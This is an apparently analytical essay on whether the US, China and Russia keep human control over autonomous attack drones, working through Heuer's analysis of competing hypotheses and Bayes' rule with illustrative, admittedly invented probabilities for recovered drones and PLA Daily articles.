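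Bode and colleagues also offer an alternative to the idea that one side will abandon human control while the other keeps it. They argue that militaries create norms through what they repeatedly do, often without announcing or debating them. Their main example is air defense, where operators may have only a few seconds to veto an attack. To exercise meaningful control, operators would need to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question what the software proposes. The studies Bode and colleagues cite found that these conditions are often not met. The United States has nevertheless presented Phalanx and Aegis in Geneva as models of how people and machines should work together.

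If they are right, human control can weaken in all three countries without anyone deciding to give it up. Air defense is a special case, since its targets are mostly missiles and aircraft and there is rarely time to deliberate. But American forces struck a thousand targets in a day in Iran, so the problem may not be confined to air defense. An American who looks only for a dramatic Chinese decision to remove humans could miss a gradual loss of control at home.

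The study's description of Russia's use of AI in Ukraine as minimal was fair in early 2023 but is now out of date. The newer evidence from recovered Russian drones deserves more weight than anything the study reports about Russia's programs. That evidence also passes the reversal test less easily than a vote or a budget does, because the United States isn't known to have sent drones with no communications link to choose targets among civilians. Ukraine's reported tests are a closer comparison.

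### Chinese claims about American intentions

Chinese officials and commentators make similar claims about the United States, and the same tests apply to those claims. In a 2021 position paper, quoted by Bode and colleagues, the Chinese government warned that more advanced countries might use military AI to "start a war or pursue hegemony". Bode and colleagues conclude that Beijing worries less about robots escaping human control than about stronger rivals using them against China. They trace this worry partly to the quick American victory over Iraq in 1991 and to years of American drone strikes in the Middle East. Many Chinese analysts came to see the United States as the leader in applying AI and robotics to war.

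That fear has a basis in real wars and drone strikes, which are evidence of American power and a willingness to use it. But people planned the 1991 campaign, and pilots flew the drones remotely, so neither is evidence that the United States lets machines decide whom to kill. A Chinese planner could reasonably prepare for American autonomous swarms without believing that Washington had removed all limits on them.

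The most relevant official statement of 2026 is still the one that Jiang Bin, the spokesman for China's defense ministry, made in March when asked about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies. The question concerned a real dispute, so his criticism was based on more than a general suspicion of Americans. But the Pentagon had refused to accept a supplier's limits and had kept its own.

On 14 September another official, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answered a question about American AI companies that had described China's AI development as a threat. According to the Chinese news site China.com, he replied that spreading such a narrative was in nobody's interest and that countries should make AI open, inclusive and beneficial. Guo was defending China's AI industry in general. His reply isn't evidence about either country's weapons, because a government would say this whether it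 kept strict human control or had secretly given it up.

The harshest remarks came from Victor Gao, vice president of the Center for China and Globalization, who is outside the government. At a conference in Malaysia, he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and warned of "AI for evil". ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that he mentioned drones, ballistic missiles and everyday software. The United States and China are both putting AI into weapons. Gao's reported examples don't concern whether an American officer sets limits or approves strikes, so they fail the reversal test in the same way as many American claims about Chinese swarms.

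Gao also said that China would never allow any country to achieve dominance in AI. The website's headline presented his speech as a warning from "China", as if a think tank official spoke for the government. An American planner who read only the headline might take it as evidence of Beijing's intentions and ask for more autonomous drones. Chinese analysts could then cite those drones as proof that Gao had been right about Washington.

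## Weighing the evidence: a worked example

The American planner who trusts a headline about Victor Gao and the Chinese analyst who cites a new American drone both give weak evidence too much weight. This is easy to do because people can cite a speech, a wreck or a vote as evidence without saying how strongly it supports their conclusion. American intelligence analysts have used two methods that require them to state how strong the support is. One is a table, and the other is a rule of probability that takes about a minute to apply with a calculator.

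Both methods start with a list of mutually exclusive explanations. Here the explanations concern what each military allows its attack drones to do as policy or settled practice, judged by the drones with the most freedom, because the thousands of drones Russia flies by hand don't show what it lets the others do. Under *approval of each strike*, a person approves every target before any drone attacks. Under *bounded delegation* and *abandonment*, as defined earlier, some drones choose their own targets. China and Russia need separate assessments because a wrecked Russian drone isn't evidence about the PLA.

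### Crossing out explanations

Heuer, who warned CIA analysts against mirror imaging, also devised the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence fits it. It often does, but much of it would fit the other answers too. A fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill without showing which illness it is. Heuer therefore has analysts put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They take one row at a time and ask whether that item fits each explanation:

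| Evidence | Country | Abandonment | Bounded delegation | Approval of each strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recovered drone with no control link and with software that chooses targets | Russia | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Refusal to negotiate binding limits | Russia | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Articles in the military's newspaper affirming human command | China | Fits, if they are for show | Fits | Fits |
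| A display in which one operator directs 96 drones | China | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the operator approves a list of targets before launch |

Analysts then delete the rows that fit every explanation, which here leaves one row for Russia and none for China. This usefully removes three items that people spend a lot of time arguing about. Analysts then favor the explanation with the fewest conflicts. For Russia, the remaining row conflicts with approval of each strike but not with bounded delegation or abandonment. The method therefore doesn't separate those two explanations, and the American claim about rivals depends on the difference between them.

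Counting only contradictions also wastes information. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence. Four pieces strongly support the first hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. One piece weakly supports the second hypothesis, one weakly contradicts it and three are neutral. Heuer's method favors the second hypothesis because the evidence against it is weaker.

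They also tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had to judge from 12 clues which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. Those who had just learned the method were better at rating how useful each clue was, but slightly worse at judging the person's tribe. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61 percent.

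The test was a little unfair to Heuer because the researchers supplied all four possible answers, and much of his table's value is in helping people think of explanations they would have missed. They also supplied exact figures for every clue, which nobody has for the PLA. Still, the result is a good reason to use the table to list explanations and another method to weigh them.

### Bayes' rule and the recovered drone

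Heuer mentions that, instead of writing "fits" or "conflicts", an analyst can estimate how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Statisticians call this figure the *likelihood*, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a probability. The analyst starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the likelihood of the evidence under that explanation, and divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100 percent.

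In this example, each country starts with a 20 percent chance of abandonment, a 50 percent chance of bounded delegation and a 30 percent chance of human approval of each strike. These figures and all the likelihoods below are invented to show the method and are not estimates of what China or Russia is doing. Because both countries start with the same probabilities, any difference at the end comes from the evidence.

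Suppose Ukraine recovers a Russian drone that has no control link and carries software that chooses targets and starts the attack. An army that had abandoned control would probably build drones like this, so the likelihood under abandonment is 0.8. An army that practiced bounded delegation might build them too, but it might prefer to keep a link so that somebody could call off a mistaken attack, so the likelihood under bounded delegation is 0.4. Both figures would be very different if the drone didn't carry that software.

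An army that required approval of each strike would have almost no use for such a drone, so the likelihood of finding one under this explanation is only 0.02. The likelihood is above zero because the drone could be an unauthorized experiment or the investigators could have missed a part. Schweitzer warns in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* against ever using zero, because once an explanation's probability is multiplied by zero, no later evidence can raise it.

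| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of the drone | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 44% |
| Bounded delegation | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 55% |
| Approval of each strike | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 2% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.366 | 100%, before rounding |

The evidence from the drone nearly rules out human approval of each strike. It more than doubles the probability of abandonment, but the probability of bounded delegation also rises and remains slightly higher.

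Now suppose an official assumes that humans either approve each strike or have given up control. The official would conclude from the same wreck and figures that there is a 98 percent chance Russia has given up control. But more than half of that 98 percent is the probability of bounded delegation, which the Pentagon's own directive permits.

People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree about how much the drone wreck should shift them. The wreck is twice as probable under abandonment as under bounded delegation, so it doubles the odds of abandonment against bounded delegation from 20:50 to 40:50. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* treats this ratio as the measure of how diagnostic a piece of evidence is. A skeptic who started with 5 percent for abandonment, 55 for bounded delegation and 40 for approval would end with about 15, 82 and 3. That 15 percent for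 abandonment is still far from the first analyst's 44 percent because the two started with different odds.

### Which judgment matters most

The likelihoods are guesses, so it is worth changing them one at a time to see what happens:

| Change to the example | Abandonment | Bounded delegation | Approval of each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 55% | 2% |
| Likelihood under approval rises from 0.02 to 0.10 | 41% | 51% | 8% |
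| Likelihood under bounded delegation rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Likelihood under bounded delegation falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 60% | 38% | 2% |

The second row uses a higher likelihood that the investigators overlooked something, such as a fiber-optic cable spool. Multiplying that likelihood by five lowers the probability of abandonment by only about three percentage points. Doubling or halving the likelihood under bounded delegation changes that probability by 15 points or more.

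The result therefore depends most on how often an army that sets limits would build a drone without a link. If jamming makes radio links useless near the front, such an army has almost as much reason to leave them out as one that sets no limits, and 0.8 may be a better estimate than 0.4. Ukraine's reported test of drones that cut their own communications is some reason to take the higher figure seriously. At 0.8, the drone would no longer help distinguish abandonment from bounded delegation.

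An analyst could also choose the likelihoods to get a particular answer. Schweitzer, whose CIA office used Bayes' rule in the mid-1970s to estimate the chance of war in the Middle East and elsewhere, found that this happened, but rarely. Analysts can make this harder by writing down the likelihoods before calculating, and by asking someone who expects a different answer to choose their own set.

People's views about a country also affect which reports they believe. Zlotnick writes that an analyst in 1962 might have doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles near Havana because he doubted that Moscow would be foolish enough to send them. Readers may likewise be too quick to accept a Ukrainian account of a wreck if they already think Russia has abandoned human control, or too quick to dismiss it if they doubt that Russia has.

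Schweitzer's office has only a limited record of success with the method. Its studies correctly indicated no war in the periods they covered, but he admits that this doesn't show whether they would have provided warning of one.

### What one newspaper article adds

Suppose *PLA Daily* prints an article saying that human commanders must make the final decision. A Chinese military that practiced bounded delegation or required approval of each strike would very probably print it, so both likelihoods are 0.9. A military that had abandoned human control would also have reasons to print it, since the idea is orthodox and reassures readers, but it might be a little less keen to do so, so that likelihood is 0.7.

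The products are 0.14, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to 0.86. Dividing each by the total gives updated probabilities of about 16 percent for abandonment, 52 percent for bounded delegation and 31 percent for approval of each strike. The probability of abandonment has fallen by only four percentage points. The odds between the other two explanations are still 50:30, and more such articles would not change those odds, because both kinds of military would be equally likely to print them.

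This is typical of official statements. Schweitzer gives the example of an Israeli finance minister who describes the economy as one of "war and scarcity". An analyst thinks the minister would almost certainly say this if Israel were planning to attack Syria (0.99), but would quite probably say it even if Israel were not (0.8). If the analyst initially put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, the statement raises it only to 12 percent.

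The article also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Zlotnick points out that no government's assurance is permanent, because governments reconsider their decisions. An affirmation of human command from 2018 is therefore evidence mainly of the PLA's position that year.

Some readers would go further and treat the article as a sign that China is hiding something. American analysts made this mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq said the aluminum tubes it had bought were for rockets, which was essentially true, but the analysts dismissed this as a cover story for a nuclear program. According to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

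This violates Bayes' rule. If articles affirming human command made abandonment more likely, their absence would have to make it less likely. But hardly anyone who distrusts *PLA Daily* would be reassured if it stopped printing them.

### Many reports of the same thing

Analysts can apply Bayes' rule again whenever new evidence arrives, using the previous result as the new starting point. This works only if each item adds information that the earlier ones did not.

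If three organizations report on the same recovered drone and an analyst applies the drone's likelihoods three times, the probability of abandonment rises to 76 percent, even though all three reports rest on the same piece of evidence. Counting ten newspaper articles separately would cut the probability of abandonment in China from 20 percent to 2 percent. Counting each of the 153 affirmations that Jaehwan Lim found in *PLA Daily* for 2025 would reduce it to almost zero, which is absurd because they all come from one newspaper under one authority.

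A second item of evidence adds almost nothing if, given the first, it was almost certain to follow whichever explanation is true. Editors who have accepted one article will probably accept the next, whether or not the PLA means what it prints. Similarly, once one organization has published photographs of a wreck, others will write about them.

Schweitzer's office asked analysts who saw two overlapping items to rate only one. But eight years of articles provide more evidence than one article, so the best approach is to treat the series as a single item and estimate how probable it would be under each explanation. If the likelihood of such a series is 0.6 for a military that had abandoned control and stays at 0.9 under the other two explanations, the probability of abandonment falls to 14 percent instead of 16.

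A second drone from the same production line adds more than a repeated report of the first would, because it makes it less likely that the first was a one-off experiment. But both drones reflect the same design decision, so the second adds little evidence about whether commanders set limits, and much less than a captured order would.

The Iraq case shows how unreliable reports can seem to confirm one another. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, about mobile factories for biological weapons. He had made the story up. Three other informants, with one report each, seemed to confirm it, but they were also unreliable: one later withdrew his account, and the CIA and a foreign intelligence service had already judged another to be a fabricator. The WMD Commission also found that frequent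 reports to the president on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

Ordinary readers can make the same mistake. *The Illusion of Consensus* describes four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when the reports supporting it all relied on one source as when they drew on independent primary sources. Other experiments have found people more alert to the difference, so their judgment may depend on how clearly they can see where each claim came from. An analyst can make that clearer by writing the original source beside each item. For much of the evidence about Russian drones, that source would be the same Ukrainian agency or the same expert.

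### What would separate abandonment from bounded delegation

Heuer's last step is to name in advance the observations that would change the conclusion, because it is then harder to explain them away when they appear. These would do the most to separate the two explanations that the wreck leaves close together:

- **Orders.** Launch orders from several units that specify a type of target, a small area and a time limit would favor bounded delegation. Orders without such limits would favor abandonment.
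- **Rules of engagement**, the standing instructions on when troops may use force. Under bounded delegation, they should name who may launch such drones and who must check for civilians first. Rules that let any crew launch without a check would favor abandonment.
- **Launch areas.** Drones that land only in parts of the front that civilians have left suggest limits. Wrecks scattered across inhabited districts suggest loose limits or none, unless commanders meant to attack civilians there.
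- **Settings and logs.** A drone's memory may show the boundaries its crew set, and what it was supposed to do if it reached one or found no target.
- **The response to errors.** Investigating a wrong strike, grounding the drones or correcting the software would favor bounded delegation, while ignoring repeated errors would favor abandonment.

Outsiders could learn some of this without a defector or a captured headquarters, by mapping where wrecks fall and comparing the software in drones recovered before and after a well-known mistake. They are much less likely to see an order. Heuer advises analysts to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence of something before writing that there is none. Outsiders could not realistically expect to see evidence of Chinese launch orders.

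Analysts should report both how likely the result is and how good the evidence is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which apply to all American intelligence agencies, define terms of likelihood as percentage ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. The 44 percent for abandonment therefore counts as "unlikely", while 46 percent would count as "roughly even chance", but that difference is meaningless when the figures are invented or are honest guesses.

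The standards also forbid analysts to combine a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in one sentence, because readers confuse them. The likelihood concerns the event, and the confidence concerns the sources and reasoning behind the judgment. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since the National Intelligence University notes that the same factors affect both. But it is still worth keeping the two apart. A judgment about the drone in this example could read:

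> The army that launched this drone very likely does not require a person to approve every strike. Confidence is moderate because the investigators examined the hardware directly but work for the army's enemy. The wreck does not show whether a commander set limits on the drone, but a captured launch order could.

"Very likely" matches the 92 percent left for abandonment and bounded delegation together when the calculation allows for a missed part.
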